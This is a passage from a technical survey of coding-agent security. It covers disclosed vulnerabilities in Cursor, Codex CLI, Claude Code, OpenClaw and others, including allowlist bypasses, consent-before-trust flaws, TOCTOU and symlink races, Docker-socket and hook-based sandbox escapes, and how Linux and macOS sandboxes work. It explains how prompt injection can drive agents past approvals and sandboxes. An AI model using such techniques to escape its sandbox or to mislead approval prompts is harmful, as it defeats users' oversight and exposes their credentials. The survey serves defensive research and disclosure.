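Approvals have the same problem over a longer period. Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, audited software for building agents and found that in four of the eight products they could measure, the action that runs after approval can differ from the one approved. Their defence is a separate gateway that stores the exact tool call, generates the approval request from it and executes the stored call after approval. If the agent submits different arguments after approval, the gateway refuses them. In scripted trials, this stopped every substitution, while approvals not tied to a specific call allowed them all.

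Storing the call fixes its arguments but not necessarily the contents of the files it uses. Hossen (2026), in *When the Approved File Is Unchanged*, measured how often those files change in 20 public code repositories. Each repository had a file that someone might approve, such as a deployment workflow, that led the run to read other files. Hossen examined 5,251 commits and found 542 that changed at least one file the run reads. In 296 of these (54.6%), the approved file itself stayed the same, so an approval tied to a hash of that file alone would have remained valid.

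These were ordinary changes with no attacker involved. One repository accounted for 130 of the 296, and the share falls to 43.6% without it. Hossen also edited local copies of two projects to show the possible harm. One edit gave a deployed service permission to write to cloud storage, and the other removed the human approval required for high-risk changes. A check of the approved file accepted both edits.

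If the approval covered every file the run reads, the user would have to approve again after about one commit in ten. That seems reasonable for a deployment. For `npm test`, the user would probably have to approve more often, since a coding agent edits files many times between commits.

The harness would also need a reliable list of the files. Hossen asked Codex and Claude Code to produce one, along with its hash, for four tasks. The hash was correct in 61 of 62 records, but the agents' choice of files varied. In 16 runs on the same deployment, the agents chose five different sets, and in two runs they left out all 42 files that described the cloud resources to be created. Hossen recommends that the harness compute the hash itself and check the agent's list against independent evidence, such as the inputs that the deployment tool records.

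### Agents that share files

Agents working on the same project can cause races for each other without any attacker. *Position* (2026) gives the example of one coding agent renaming a function in a shared file while another is still working from the old version. Each agent's edit may be correct for the version it read, but the combined program fails. Long planning times make such races more likely, as they do for web pages.

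*Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) reports an experiment with six multi-agent set-ups, each run 100 times. In five, the agents shared no changeable data, and no races occurred. In the sixth, a planner, an executor and a monitor read and updated the same workspace, and 90 of the 100 sessions had a race. The overall rate of 15% therefore depends on how many of the set-ups involve shared, changeable data. The 90% figure comes from one model, GPT-4o, and one fixed order of turns, so it may not apply to other teams of agents.

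Databases usually handle such conflicts by locking data or cancelling one of the operations. Both waste a lot of time when an operation includes several minutes of a model's reasoning. *CoAgent* (Lyu and Zhang, 2026) proposes notifying an agent when another agent changes something it has read. The agent then decides whether the change affects its plan and repairs only the affected steps, while the software reverses any changes made in the wrong order. This could save much of the work that the browser monitor would discard. But it relies on the model to recognise which changes matter, and each tool must be able to undo its actions, which a tool that sends emails cannot do.

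## Vulnerabilities disclosed in coding agents

Vulnerability reports describe flaws in products that people were already using, whereas in the experiments described so far, researchers mostly created the conditions for a failure. A researcher usually tells the maker about the flaw privately, the maker releases a fix, and one or both then publish the details. Many of these flaws receive a CVE number, which identifies them in a public catalogue, and a severity score from 0 to 10.

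Most of the flaws that have been fixed in coding agents come from a designer's mistaken assumption about one step between the tool call and its effect, for example that a certain command was harmless or that a project file was only data.

### Commands allowed by name

Cursor is a code editor that includes an AI agent. In its Auto-Run mode with an allowlist, the agent should run only listed commands without asking. Before version 2.3, however, it also ran some unlisted shell built-ins without approval, according to *CVE-2026-22708 Detail* in the US National Vulnerability Database. A built-in is a command that the shell carries out itself instead of starting another program. Cursor's check relied partly on whether a command was an executable program, and a built-in isn't one.

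Some shell built-ins set environment variables that later programs inherit, so the assumption that built-ins needed no approval was wrong. In *Cursor Allowlist Bypass (CVE-2026-22708)*, danusminimus showed that a prompt injection could change a variable without triggering an approval request, and so alter what a familiar command did next. The flaw existed even if the allowlist was empty. Some variants needed no approval. In others, the developer still had to approve a command such as `git branch`, but the approval request did not show that an earlier step had changed the command's effect.

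Danusminimus reported the flaw on 11 August 2025. Cursor called it a systemic issue in September and released the fix in January 2026. The company now describes the allowlist as "best-effort" and warns users that it can be bypassed. Anthropic similarly warns that its shell rules are not a security boundary.

Codex CLI, the command-line version of OpenAI's agent, had a more direct form of the same problem. It had a list of "safe" commands that ran outside the sandbox and without approval, because it was assumed that no argument could make them harmful. The list included `git show`, which normally just displays a recorded change but has an option that saves the output to a file. In *GitPwned*, Fogel (2026) used this option to change the project's Git settings so that a later Git command, also on the list, started a program of the attacker's choice. In the same demonstration, Codex did ask for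 approval before running a download command, so the approval check worked for commands that were not on the list.

Fogel reported the flaw on 7 January 2026. Bugcrowd, which screens such reports for OpenAI, could not reproduce it at first because the model refused the injected instruction. Fogel replied that refusals are probabilistic, and that a security design must limit the damage when the model complies. That seems right, and Adversa AI's tests with disguised commands support it. OpenAI accepted the report, rated the flaw's severity 8.6, and fixed it in version 0.95.0 on 4 February.

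Fogel suggests repairing such a list either by blocking the dangerous options of each command or by taking Git off the list and asking the user every time. Blocking particular options puts a small denylist inside the allowlist, and somebody would have to audit all of Git's many options. Asking every time is safer in theory but adds to the prompts that wear users down. ShellPlan's option rules for each tool fall between these two approaches.

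### Consent that came too late

Claude Code's folder-trust dialog protects the user only if nothing harmful from the project takes effect before the user answers. In *Caught in the Hook* (2026), Donenfeld and Vanunu of the security company Check Point reported project files that took effect before the user had answered.

CVE-2025-59536 let versions of Claude Code before 1.0.111 run a project's code before the user had accepted the trust dialog. In *Critical Vulnerabilities in Claude Code Could Enable Remote Code Execution*, ThaiCERT, Thailand's computer emergency team, traces the flaw to settings for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to outside tools. Connecting to a tool through MCP can start a server program on the user's computer.

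The other flaw, CVE-2026-21852, leaked credentials. A project setting could change the address where Claude Code sent its model requests. As soon as a user opened the project, Claude Code might send a request containing the user's API key (the secret that gives access to a paid account) before showing the trust warning. Check Point notes that an attacker with a stolen key could also expose or delete files that a team keeps in a shared workspace.

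Machine Herald (2026), a news site that publishes articles written by a language model, attributes the following dates to Check Point's timeline. Anthropic released a first fix on 26 August 2025. It fixed another way to bypass the consent step on 22 September, 19 days after Check Point reported it, and the leak of API keys on 28 December, two months after the report. Since the fixes, Claude Code starts MCP servers only after the user approves them, and it sends nothing over the network until the user has answered the trust dialog.

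In CVE-2025-59536, Claude Code acted when a project was opened, before the user had decided anything. Rashidi calls this a race between the user's decision and the project's code, which puts the flaw in the wrong class. A TOCTOU flaw requires an earlier check that has gone out of date, and there was no earlier check here. The project's files did not have to change, and the attacker did not have to time anything.

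One way to tell a race from this flaw is to ask whether freezing every other process on the machine between the check and the use would prevent it. That would stop the attack on xterm, in which another process had to swap a file, but it would not have stopped Claude Code from running the project's code too early. A race therefore calls for an atomic operation, whereas Anthropic only had to put the steps in the right order.

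### Project files that act outside the sandbox

Claude Code's sandbox on Linux uses bubblewrap, a tool that restricts a process's view of the file system. The sandbox has to keep the agent's own settings file read-only, since settings can weaken the protection. Vulners' *Claude Code Has Sandbox Escape via Persistent Configuration Injection in settings.json* describes CVE-2026-25725, a flaw that left the file unprotected if it did not exist when Claude Code started. The folder around it was writable, so a process inside the sandbox could create the file and leave settings there for later use. Anthropic fixed the flaw in version 2.1.2.

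The designers had protected the file only if it already existed, so an agent could still create a file with that name. Any rule of this kind also has to cover files that do not exist yet, because agents routinely create new ones.

Cursor had a similar problem with hooks, which are commands that run automatically at a set moment, such as the end of the agent's turn. For compatibility with Claude Code, Cursor also accepted hooks from a settings file in Claude Code's format. *The hook was already in the workspace* (Cohen, 2026) showed that the agent could write this file from inside the sandbox and that Cursor then ran the file's hooks outside it, without a dedicated approval. The sandbox worked as designed in allowing the agent to write a project file, but a component outside it treated the file as an instruction.

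Cursor fixed the flaw, CVE-2026-48124, in version 3.0.0. GCVE's *Cursor Desktop sandbox escape via Claude hook configuration* (2026), published on 15 June, gives it a severity of 8.5. In the same record, the US cybersecurity agency CISA lists no known exploitation.

Cursor had already met the same kind of flaw in other files:

- Before version 2.5, the agent could write to a project's Git settings, including hooks that Git runs automatically. MITRE's *CVE-2026-26268* dates from February 2026 and notes that the user did not have to do anything for the commands to run.
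- Git can also keep its data in a folder with a different name, which Cursor's path rules did not cover. Cursor fixed this in version 3.0.0, according to Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel (2026), in *The Week of Sandbox Escapes*.
- The agent could alter the copy of Python that a project keeps for itself. Cursor's Python extension then ran that copy outside the sandbox while it was looking for available versions. Cursor has fixed this too.

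Protecting such files one at a time is a denylist of paths, which fails in the same way as a denylist of commands. A developer's editor reads dozens of kinds of project file, and an update or new extension can add another. Cohen and colleagues therefore recommend that, where possible, programs that act on project files run under the same restrictions as the agent. They also want products to record which files the agent created, so that components outside the sandbox can treat those files as less trusted.

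Cohen proposes an approval prompt for hooks that names the command and the file it came from, but considers running hooks in the sandbox the stronger fix. The evidence on approval prompts supports that ranking. However, sandboxing may block some jobs people use hooks for, such as sending a notification or updating a shared service.

### One host name, two readings

Claude Code's sandbox can restrict network access as well as file access. The user lists approved domains, and a filter checks each requested host name against the list before the connection goes ahead. This restriction depends on the filter and the operating system interpreting the name the same way.

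Some system software treats a null byte, a character whose value is zero, as the end of a piece of text. Daily Security Review's *Anthropic Silently Fixed Claude Code Null-Byte Sandbox Escape* reports that Claude Code's network filter read past a null byte in a name and found an approved domain at the end, while the operating system stopped at the byte and connected to whatever came before it. Li found a similar validation gap between command gates and Bash.

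The flaw existed from 20 October 2025 until 31 March 2026, when Anthropic fixed it in version 2.1.88. It was most serious for agents that process repository comments in automated build systems, because a comment can contain a prompt injection and the build system often holds passwords. Aonan Guan, who found the flaw, reported it on 3 April, three days after the fix.

Anthropic published the code change without a security notice, and nobody assigned a CVE number, so an organisation still on an older version had no warning that the update mattered. The public learned of the flaw from Guan in May. But Anthropic cannot have ignored Guan's report, because the fix came before the report.

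In October 2026, Smalley (2026) reported in *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* that the security company AIR had found a flaw in Vercel Sandbox's network filter that could let an agent send data outside its approved networks. Smalley also reported that Vercel had told AIR it needed time to find a fix.

### Safety settings under the model's control

In OpenClaude, an open-source coding agent, the model's tool calls for shell commands included a field that turned off the sandbox. The default settings also allowed commands to run outside the sandbox, so a prompt injection could make the model disable the protection for any command. *CVE-2026-42074* (2026), from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, rates the flaw critical, with a severity score of 9.3. OpenClaude fixed it in version 0.5.1.

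The design is hard to defend because the project's own threat model described the language model as untrusted, yet the model's output determined whether the rules applied to that output. Fogel describes a related flaw from September 2025 in Codex CLI, which set the boundary of the writable area based on a working folder that the model had supplied.

Such a field has a legitimate use, because some commands cannot work inside a sandbox and an agent needs a way to report this. The harness can accept the field as a request, show it to the user, and keep the sandbox on until the user agrees. It should not treat a value from the model as the user's decision.

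### A race in OpenClaw

None of the flaws so far depends on timing. The best record of confirmed TOCTOU flaws comes from OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can keep its file operations inside a sandbox. *Sandbox writeFile commit could race outside the validated path* (2026), an entry in the OSV database of open-source vulnerabilities, describes a race in how OpenClaw wrote files (CVE-2026-32977).

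Suppose the agent wants to save a file as `notes/today.txt` inside the folder where it may write. The vulnerable version worked roughly as follows:

1. The harness checked that the path led to a place inside the permitted folder.
2. It prepared the file, then checked again that the destination was safe.
3. It had the container move the finished file into place, and it identified the destination by the original path.
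4. The container looked up that path from the beginning and put the file wherever the path now led.

The race window was between the last safety check and the move. During that time, code already running in the sandbox could replace the `notes` folder with a symbolic link to a folder outside the permitted area. The move would then put the file in that outside folder instead of the location the harness had approved. Bishop and Dilger's formula for paths describes this case.

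The misplaced file stayed among the files visible to the container, so the race did not give the attacker access to the whole computer. The attacker could still use it to damage files the policy was meant to protect, including any the container shared with the host.

OpenClaw fixed the race in March, in version 2026.3.11. The harness now determines the real location of the parent folder and ties the final move to that location instead of looking up the original path again. This is reliable if the program keeps a reference to the folder itself, such as an open descriptor, but keeping only a cleaned-up path would leave a smaller version of the same race.

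The maintainers had already anchored three other operations (deleting, renaming and creating folders) but had overlooked the last step of writing. A series of advisories from the same spring describes similar omissions. GitLab's *OpenClaw's TOCTOU symlink race in writeFileWithinRoot*, dated 2 March 2026, lists a race in another writing function. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-25112* describes a race in the handling of images and other media, where OpenClaw checked a path in one place and read the file in another. Version 2026.3.1 fixed this by moving media reads to shared functions that enforce the boundary when they open the file.

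Other file-reading code did not yet work that way. *Sandbox escape via TOCTOU race in remote FS bridge readFile* (2026), also from OSV, reports that reads from a remote sandbox still checked the path and then read the file in a separate step until version 2026.3.31. The same version fixed how OpenClaw deletes files and creates folders when it applies a set of edits, according to OSV's *Sandbox file operations use check-then-act, bypassing fd-based TOCTOU defenses* (2026). The maintainers accepted that report but narrowed its scope because it included editing functions that they did not consider affected.

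OpenClaw had another race condition, in how it read files through a component called OpenShell, until version 2026.4.22. The fix is close to the textbook remedy. According to OSV's *OpenShell FS bridge reads pin and verify the opened file* (2026), OpenClaw now opens the file without following a symbolic link where the system allows this, checks the opened file through its descriptor, and rejects unsafe hard links.

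These are six races in one product within about two months, all with the same basic cause. They suggest that knowing the fix is not enough, because a program may access files in dozens of places, and each place that still uses a path after checking it needs the fix. Routing every file operation through a few safe functions makes an omission less likely, provided developers cannot easily bypass them.

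Sources disagree about the severity of the OpenShell race. GitHub's advisory scores it 6.8 and describes the attack as local and difficult. The corresponding CVE record, OSV's *Time-of-Check/Time-of-Use Race Condition in OpenShell FS Bridge* (2026), scores it 8.3 and describes the attack as easy and possible over a network. Borisov and colleagues' experiments suggest that a race shouldn't be discounted just because its window is short, but they don't settle which score is right for OpenShell.

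### Symbolic links and misleading prompts

Symbolic links can also defeat a check without a race. *GhostApproval*, published by the cloud-security company Wiz on 8 July 2026, describes repositories in which an apparently harmless project file was a link to a sensitive file elsewhere. When the agent edited the project file, it changed the sensitive one. The link was there from the start and did not change.

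Wiz found versions of this flaw in six coding agents. In Cursor and in Antigravity, Google's coding editor, the approval prompt showed the link's name instead of the file it pointed to, so the user approved a different edit from the one that took place. Amazon Q Developer wrote the file before the user could approve the edit and offered only an "Undo" button afterwards. Google released a fix on 22 May and Amazon on 27 May (CVE-2026-12958). Cursor fixed the flaw in version 3.0 and published CVE-2026-50549 on 5 June. Wiz also reported related problems to the makers of Augment and Windsurf, who had acknowledged the reports but not announced a fix by the time of publication.

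Anthropic rejected the report on Claude Code, arguing that the case fell outside its threat model because the user had confirmed that they trusted the folder and then approved the edit. Wiz answered that consent requires accurate information. In its test, the model had identified the link's real target in its reasoning, but the approval prompt showed only the harmless name.

Wiz's argument about the prompt is stronger, because a user who trusts a folder has not agreed to edits outside it, and the prompt was the user's only chance to notice such an edit. Anthropic's position is more reasonable for harm inside the folder, where no product can distinguish a malicious project from an unusual one with certainty.

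Claude Code now resolves symbolic links and warns the user before writing to sensitive files. Anthropic told Wiz that it had added this warning in version 2.1.32 on 5 February, nine days before the report, as a result of its own review. But Wiz lists the later version 2.1.42 as affected. Both statements could be true if the early warning did not cover the case Wiz tested, and neither company has said whether it did.

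### The dispute over Pillar's findings

Vendors and researchers disagreed more openly in July 2026, when Pillar Security published seven findings in one week. The company, which sells protection for AI systems, had examined Cursor, Codex, and Google's Gemini CLI and Antigravity. Cohen and colleagues at Pillar concluded that in almost every case the agent only had to write something that a trusted program outside the sandbox would later use, without breaking the sandbox itself.

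| Finding | Product | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Git command allowed by name | Codex CLI | Fixed, bounty paid |
| Hooks in a project file | Cursor | Fixed |
| Git data under another folder name | Cursor | Fixed |
| Altered copy of Python | Cursor | Fixed |
| Access to Docker | Cursor | Fixed |
| Access to Docker | Codex CLI | Bounty paid, but classed as informational |
| Access to Docker | Gemini CLI | Declined as documented behaviour |
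| Two gaps in the sandbox | Antigravity | Accepted as valid, with lower severity |

Docker Desktop runs containers on a developer's computer through a background service with extensive privileges. In *One Docker socket to rule them all* (2026), Lisichkin reported that an agent with network access could use this service to perform actions that its own sandbox prohibited. Lisichkin's account shows that only Cursor fixed the issue, although Techzine's *Researchers bypass sandbox security in Cursor, Codex, and Gemini CLI* describes it as resolved and Pillar's summary table lists it as fixed.

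Cursor agreed that its sandbox should have prevented this and rated the flaw high severity. OpenAI agreed that the behaviour was unintended but noted that it depended on the user's configuration. In the current version of its permission system, a program in the sandbox can reach a local service such as Docker only if the user has explicitly allowed it. OpenAI therefore did not consider the finding an escape from the default sandbox and declined to request a CVE number. The Gemini CLI team pointed to its documentation, which explains the risk.

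OpenAI's reasoning is sound if users have to allow Docker separately, because anyone who does so has extended the agent's reach on purpose. Lisichkin, however, describes turning on network access and mentions no separate permission for Docker. OpenAI's reply refers to its current permissions, so they may be describing different versions. If network access alone was once enough to let the agent use Docker, many users would not have understood what they had enabled.

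Gemini CLI's reliance on documentation is a weaker response. Documentation helps users who read it before choosing a setting, but it does not limit what a hijacked agent can do. Although it is fair to call a documented behaviour known, documentation is a poor reason to leave that behaviour unchanged when another vendor has shown that a fix is possible.

The Antigravity findings concerned a macOS sandbox profile that allows anything it does not forbid, and project settings that the editor may act on outside the sandbox. Google classed both as valid but lowered their severity because they were hard to exploit. An attacker would need social engineering, or a developer who trusted a repository containing a prompt injection.

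Pillar replied that trusting a poisoned repository is an everyday risk for people who use coding agents, according to The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them*. Developers download unfamiliar projects all the time, and reading them is part of an agent's job. Google's record partly supports this reply, since the company has fixed other flaws that required a hostile document or project. One was the symbolic-link flaw that Wiz reported, which required a malicious repository. CyberScoop reports that Google also fixed an earlier Pillar finding, which completely bypassed Antigravity's secure mode, and paid a bounty for it.

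Still, Google can lower a flaw's severity score without denying the flaw. The score should reflect how many conditions an attack requires, and an attack that needs a particular project, a compliant model and an action by the user is less urgent than one that needs only the project. Google may be right to rank the two flaws differently, even if it should repair both.

The two sides also disagree about how to fix the flaw. In *A time bomb in .vscode* (2026), Lisichkin argues against just adding another file to a list of protected names, because the next overlooked file would recreate the problem. A list of the few paths an agent may write to would be stricter, but it would disrupt ordinary work. Lisichkin proposes that the editor stop running settings that an agent wrote. That addresses the cause, but a user who asks an agent to set up automatic builds would then have to approve the result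 separately.

Pillar's product tracks which programs act on files that an agent wrote, so Pillar benefits when customers see those interactions as the central danger. The vendors benefit from low severity scores and from treating a risk as the user's choice. The two sides largely agree on the facts of each finding and mostly argue about which conditions count as normal use.

### Pwn2Own's test of ordinary use

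Pwn2Own, a hacking contest run by the Zero Day Initiative, included a category for coding agents at its 2026 Berlin event, with Claude Code, Codex and Cursor as targets. According to Rashidi's summary of the rules, an entry had to exploit the agent through a common task involving something the contestant controlled, such as a repository or a web page. The judges excluded attacks that only made a model produce forbidden text, and attacks that needed an unsafe mode or one without permission checks.

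These rules partly support both sides of the July dispute. Under them, a hostile repository counts as part of ordinary use, which is also Pillar's view. An attack that works only after the user has removed the protections gets no credit, which resembles OpenAI's objection.

Contestants demonstrated vulnerabilities in all three agents. One entry earned $40,000 for exploiting Codex through a single flaw in how the agent handled special characters in its input. Two entries exploited Cursor. Several attempts on Claude Code and Codex used flaws already reported to the vendor; the contest calls such attempts collisions.

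The results are valuable because the organiser, rather than the finder or the vendor, decided whether an attack counted. They confirm that flaws in coding agents are exploitable in normal use, not only in a researcher's preferred settings. The collisions show that different teams found the same flaws independently, so a criminal could have found them too. But the contest did not include Gemini CLI or Antigravity, and its results are not evidence about the findings that Google downgraded.

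Ashkenazi and Tsukerman of Palo Alto Networks also found the same kinds of flaw repeatedly. Their Black Hat Asia 2026 talk, *Bad Vibes: Pwning Coding Agents 70 Times With The Same Bugs*, was grouped into command injection, file-system flaws and sandbox escapes, which are broadly the classes in the reports above.

### Why the reports cannot rank products

The number of entries for each product does not show that Cursor and OpenClaw are the most dangerous. Four of Pillar's seven findings involve Cursor, but Pillar chose which products to examine and for how long. A product with no reported flaws may be well built, or researchers may not have examined it.

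The count also depends on how a project discloses its fixes. OpenClaw issued separate advisories for race conditions with nearly the same cause, while the null-byte flaw in Claude Code never received a CVE number. Ranking projects by CVE count would penalise the more open one. Pillar lists the Docker finding once, although it affected three products and each vendor classified it differently.

The reports also don't show how often such flaws cause harm. CISA recorded no exploitation of Cursor's hook flaw, but its record would not include attacks that left no trace. Calculating a rate would require the number of sessions in which users were exposed, which no vendor has published for any of these flaws.

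The time a vendor takes to release a fix looks like a fairer comparison, and several reports give enough dates to calculate it.

| Flaw | Product | Days from report to fix |
|---|---|---|
| Further way around the consent step | Claude Code | 19 |
| Git command allowed by name | Codex CLI | 28 |
| Bypass of secure mode | Antigravity | 53 |
| Leak of API keys | Claude Code | 61 |
| Misleading link or late consent | Amazon Q Developer | 83 |
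| Misleading link | Antigravity | 85 |
| Misleading link | Cursor | 98 |
| Built-ins without approval | Cursor | About 150 |

These figures cover both easy and hard repairs. OpenAI could change one entry in a list, whereas Cursor said its problem with built-ins was systemic. The three products with the link flaw are the most comparable, and their figures differ by only about two weeks. The table also omits all reports that vendors declined, which would have no end date.

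A comparison between products would require running the same attacks against each product's default settings in the same month, with attacks that were not chosen with one product in mind. GuardFall partly did this for command filters, but it did not test every filter with the same number of commands. It also did not cover the step at which most of Cursor's flaws occurred, when a program outside the sandbox uses a file that the agent has written.

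## Process isolation and how well it holds

Chen and Lin found that denylists meant to stop an agent from reading a file missed, on average, more than 200 ways of reading it. In all of them, a process has to open the file through the kernel. Process isolation applies its limit at that step, so one rule covers `cat`, `cp`, a Python script and a program the agent has just written, however the shell expanded the command.

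The kernel allows or denies each request when a process makes it, so it doesn't have to predict what a program will do, and Rice's theorem is not an obstacle. Any process that a command starts inherits the command's limits. According to OpenAI's *Sandbox*, this includes Git, package managers and test runners that Codex launches.

### How Linux refuses a read

Suppose a project's test suite contains a line that opens the developer's private SSH key, which gives access to other machines. The harness has a policy that tests may read only the project and the system's own programs. Linux offers three features for enforcing such a policy:

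- A namespace gives a process its own view of something, such as the tree of folders or the network.
- Seccomp filters the system calls that a process may make.
- Landlock lets a program without administrator rights limit itself and its descendants to certain folders.

The harness sets these limits on a new process and then starts npm in it. Neither npm nor any program it starts can lift them. When the test reaches the line that opens the key, the following happens:

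1. The test script makes a system call to open the file and passes the key's path.
2. The seccomp filter runs first. It can't check the path, and since tests open files all the time, it lets the call through. It would have stopped a call that tests never need, such as one that loads new code into the kernel.
3. The kernel looks up the path in the process's own view of the folders. If the harness left the developer's home folder out of that view, the script receives the error "No such file or directory".
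4. If the folder is visible, the kernel makes its ordinary permission check. The tests run as the developer, who owns the key, so the check passes.
5. Landlock goes up from the file through the folders that contain it, looking for one that the policy allows. It finds none, and the script receives "Permission denied" instead of a file descriptor.

Landlock checks access while the kernel is opening the file, so there is no race window between the check and the open. Replacing the path with a symbolic link would not help an attacker, because Landlock checks the file the kernel reached rather than the path used to reach it. But it checks only when a process opens something, so any descriptor the process already held when the restrictions took effect keeps working.

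Products combine the three features differently. Claude Code uses bubblewrap, a tool built on namespaces. Codex uses bubblewrap with seccomp by default, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. Haugland (2026) explains in *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents* that Cursor chose Landlock and seccomp. Developers can list files for Cursor's agent to ignore, and the sandbox covers each one with a copy that no process inside can read or change. Finding and covering these files is the slowest part of the Linux version.

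### How macOS refuses it

On a Mac, all three products use Seatbelt, a sandbox built into the operating system. The harness writes a profile of rules and starts the command under it. Seatbelt then applies the profile to the command and all its descendant processes. A rule can match paths by pattern, so it also covers files that do not exist yet.

Bubblewrap can't directly stop a sandboxed command from creating a protected settings file, so on Linux Claude Code puts an empty, read-only file in its place while the command runs. This closes the kind of gap behind CVE-2026-25725, in which a missing settings file went unprotected. If something kills the session before Claude Code removes the empty files, they stay behind and later attempts to save settings fail.

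Apple deprecated Seatbelt in 2016, but Chrome and other major programs still depend on it. Haugland's team considered three alternatives for Cursor. Apple's newer App Sandbox would have required Cursor to sign every program an agent might run, including programs the agent had altered. Containers would have limited agents to Linux software, and virtual machines took too long to start and used too much memory.

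### What the process still shares with the host

Seatbelt and the Linux features restrict what the agent's commands can reach, but the commands still use the developer's own kernel and file system. Other kinds of isolation move more of the system inside the boundary.

A container has its own folder tree and network, built from namespaces, but its processes make system calls to the kernel of the host computer. A kernel bug that affects one container therefore affects every container on that host, as *Tracekit Box* (2026) points out. gVisor places a second kernel, which runs as an ordinary program, between the container and the host's kernel. A microVM, or small virtual machine, has its own complete kernel and runs on simulated hardware. Firecracker, a widely used program for running microVMs, simulates only a few devices to give attackers less to exploit.

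| Isolation | What handles the system calls | What the process still shares with the host |
|---|---|---|
| Linux features or Seatbelt | The host's kernel | The kernel, and every file and service that the policy leaves open |
| Container | The host's kernel | The kernel and the runtime that sets up the container |
| gVisor | A separate kernel running as a program | The host's kernel, through gVisor |
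| MicroVM | The virtual machine's own kernel | The processor, the virtualisation software and the simulated devices |

With any of the last three, the process also shares every folder, socket and network route that someone passes in from the host. If a microVM has the developer's home folder attached, the private keys in that folder are as exposed to the process as they would be without a sandbox.

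### What isolation costs

*Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes an agent deployment in healthcare, reports that gVisor added 2 to 5 milliseconds to each new network connection and made sequential file reads about 20% to 40% slower. These delays mattered little because each call to the language model took between 500 and 3,000 milliseconds and the agents seldom waited for files. The slower reads would matter more for a coding agent that compiles a large project. According to *Sandlock* (2026), gVisor can also cause compatibility problems for build tools that depend on the fine details of system calls.

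A Firecracker microVM starts in the low hundreds of milliseconds, according to *Tracekit Box*. Full virtual machines often take tens of seconds, according to *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* (2025). Whether the microVM's delay matters depends on how often the harness starts one. *Sandlock* gives the example of a single 50-millisecond Python call. If the harness starts a new microVM for that call and startup takes 200 milliseconds, the call takes five times as long. Over a session of 300 commands, starting a microVM for each one adds a minute. Sharing one microVM across the session adds only 0.2 seconds, but a command can then leave behind files or processes that affect the next one. *Sandlock* is meant to avoid this trade-off by confining each call with Landlock-style limits, and its design goal is to start in under 10 milliseconds.

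Isolation can obstruct work as well as slow it down. *SideKernel* (2026) compares five microVM sandboxes for coding agents on Macs in 23 usability tests. Docker Sandboxes and SideKernel passed 19 tests each, while SmolVM, Microsandbox and Shuru passed 12 each. None passed all 23. SideKernel's developers ran the comparison, and they caution that the result holds only for the obstacles they tested and that the products have different purposes.

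Simpler sandboxes also break some tools. Docker does not work inside Claude Code's sandbox, and neither does Git over SSH on a Mac. When the sandbox blocks a command, many harnesses offer to run it again outside the sandbox. Zhong and colleagues found that repeated offers lead some users to turn the sandbox off.

A sandbox can also reduce interruptions for the user. Haugland reports that sandboxed agents in Cursor stop 40% less often than unsandboxed ones, because they need permission only to leave the sandbox. This is Cursor's own figure, given without a sample size, and it measures interruptions, not harm. But with fewer permission prompts, users should be more attentive to those that remain.

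### Defaults in current products

Sandboxes protect only the people who run them, so default settings matter a great deal. The table summarises what vendors document for shell commands on a developer's own computer. Zed is a code editor with a built-in agent.

| Agent | Sandbox | May write to | May read | Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Off until the user turns it on | Working folder, a temporary folder | Nearly the whole computer | Asks about each new domain |
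| Codex | On | Workspace, temporary folders | Files outside the workspace too, unless the user excludes them | Off |
| Cursor | On | Workspace, temporary folders | The whole system | Blocked except for allowed domains |
| Zed | On | Project folders except `.git` | No default limit listed | Off |

Zhong and colleagues compared six harnesses and found that Gemini CLI and VS Code Copilot also left the sandbox off by default, and that OpenCode had no sandbox.

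Some products run commands without the sandbox if it can't start. Claude Code does so when a required program is missing, unless the user has set it to exit instead. Cursor asks for approval before running commands on Linux systems too old for its sandbox, according to Cursor's *Terminal*. Asking for approval is safer, but it brings back the prompts the sandbox was meant to replace.

Claude Code can also retry a blocked command outside the sandbox. In its manual mode, the user normally has to approve the retry, but an allow rule that matches the command also approves it. If a developer once told Claude Code to stop asking about `npm test`, and the sandbox later blocks something the tests do, Claude Code may rerun them unsandboxed without a prompt. A strict mode disables these retries, but commands that the user has excluded from the sandbox still run outside it.

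### Files that stay readable

The read that Linux blocked in the example above would succeed under the default policy in both Claude Code and Cursor. Anthropic warns that sandboxed commands can read credential files by default and that Claude Code has no built-in list of files to protect. Cursor's *sandbox.json reference* states that the folder with the user's SSH keys is always readable under the default setting. Under a stricter setting, the only readable file in that folder is the list of known servers.

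The vendors do this because compilers, libraries and settings are scattered over the whole computer, and as Haugland notes, even a basic build or test may need access that nobody expected. So the defaults mostly restrict writing and rely on the network limits to keep stolen secrets from leaving. Anthropic stresses that the file and network limits depend on each other. Without a network limit, a hijacked agent could send out SSH keys, and without a file limit, it could alter the system to gain network access.

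But the sandbox covers only shell commands. If a test prints the key, the harness returns the output to the model, whose other tools work outside the sandbox. In Claude Code, for example, the sandbox's list of allowed domains does not apply to the tool that fetches web pages. Hooks and local MCP servers run with the user's full access. To bring all of these inside one boundary, Anthropic recommends running the whole Claude Code process in a container, a virtual machine or its separate sandbox runtime.

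A more reliable way to protect a secret is to keep it out of the process. Claude Code can give sandboxed commands a placeholder instead of a real access token. A proxy, a program outside the sandbox that relays network requests, inserts the real token when a request goes to a permitted host, so the command can use the token without having it to leak. The cloud version of Codex makes secrets available only while the environment is being set up and removes them before the agent starts.

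The products also differ in how they protect files that other programs act on. Codex makes a project's entire `.git` folder read-only, while Cursor protects only the hooks and a few settings in it. Zed does not let the agent request write access to `.git`. Protecting the whole folder covers Git files that nobody has yet recognized as a risk, but it also blocks ordinary commits.

### Sockets to more powerful programs

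Processes on the same machine often communicate through a Unix socket, a connection point that appears as a file. The sandbox does not limit the permissions of the program at the other end. The usual example is Docker's service, which Lisichkin used. Anthropic warns that access to Docker's socket amounts to access to the host.

A separate network namespace does not stop a process from connecting to a Unix socket that it can reach through the file system. On Linux, Claude Code can block these sockets with a seccomp filter, but the filter is optional and users have to install it. Without it, a sandboxed command may be able to reach any local service that accepts connections from the developer's account. On Windows, where Claude Code's sandbox runs inside a Linux subsystem, a command can use one such socket to start programs on the Windows host.

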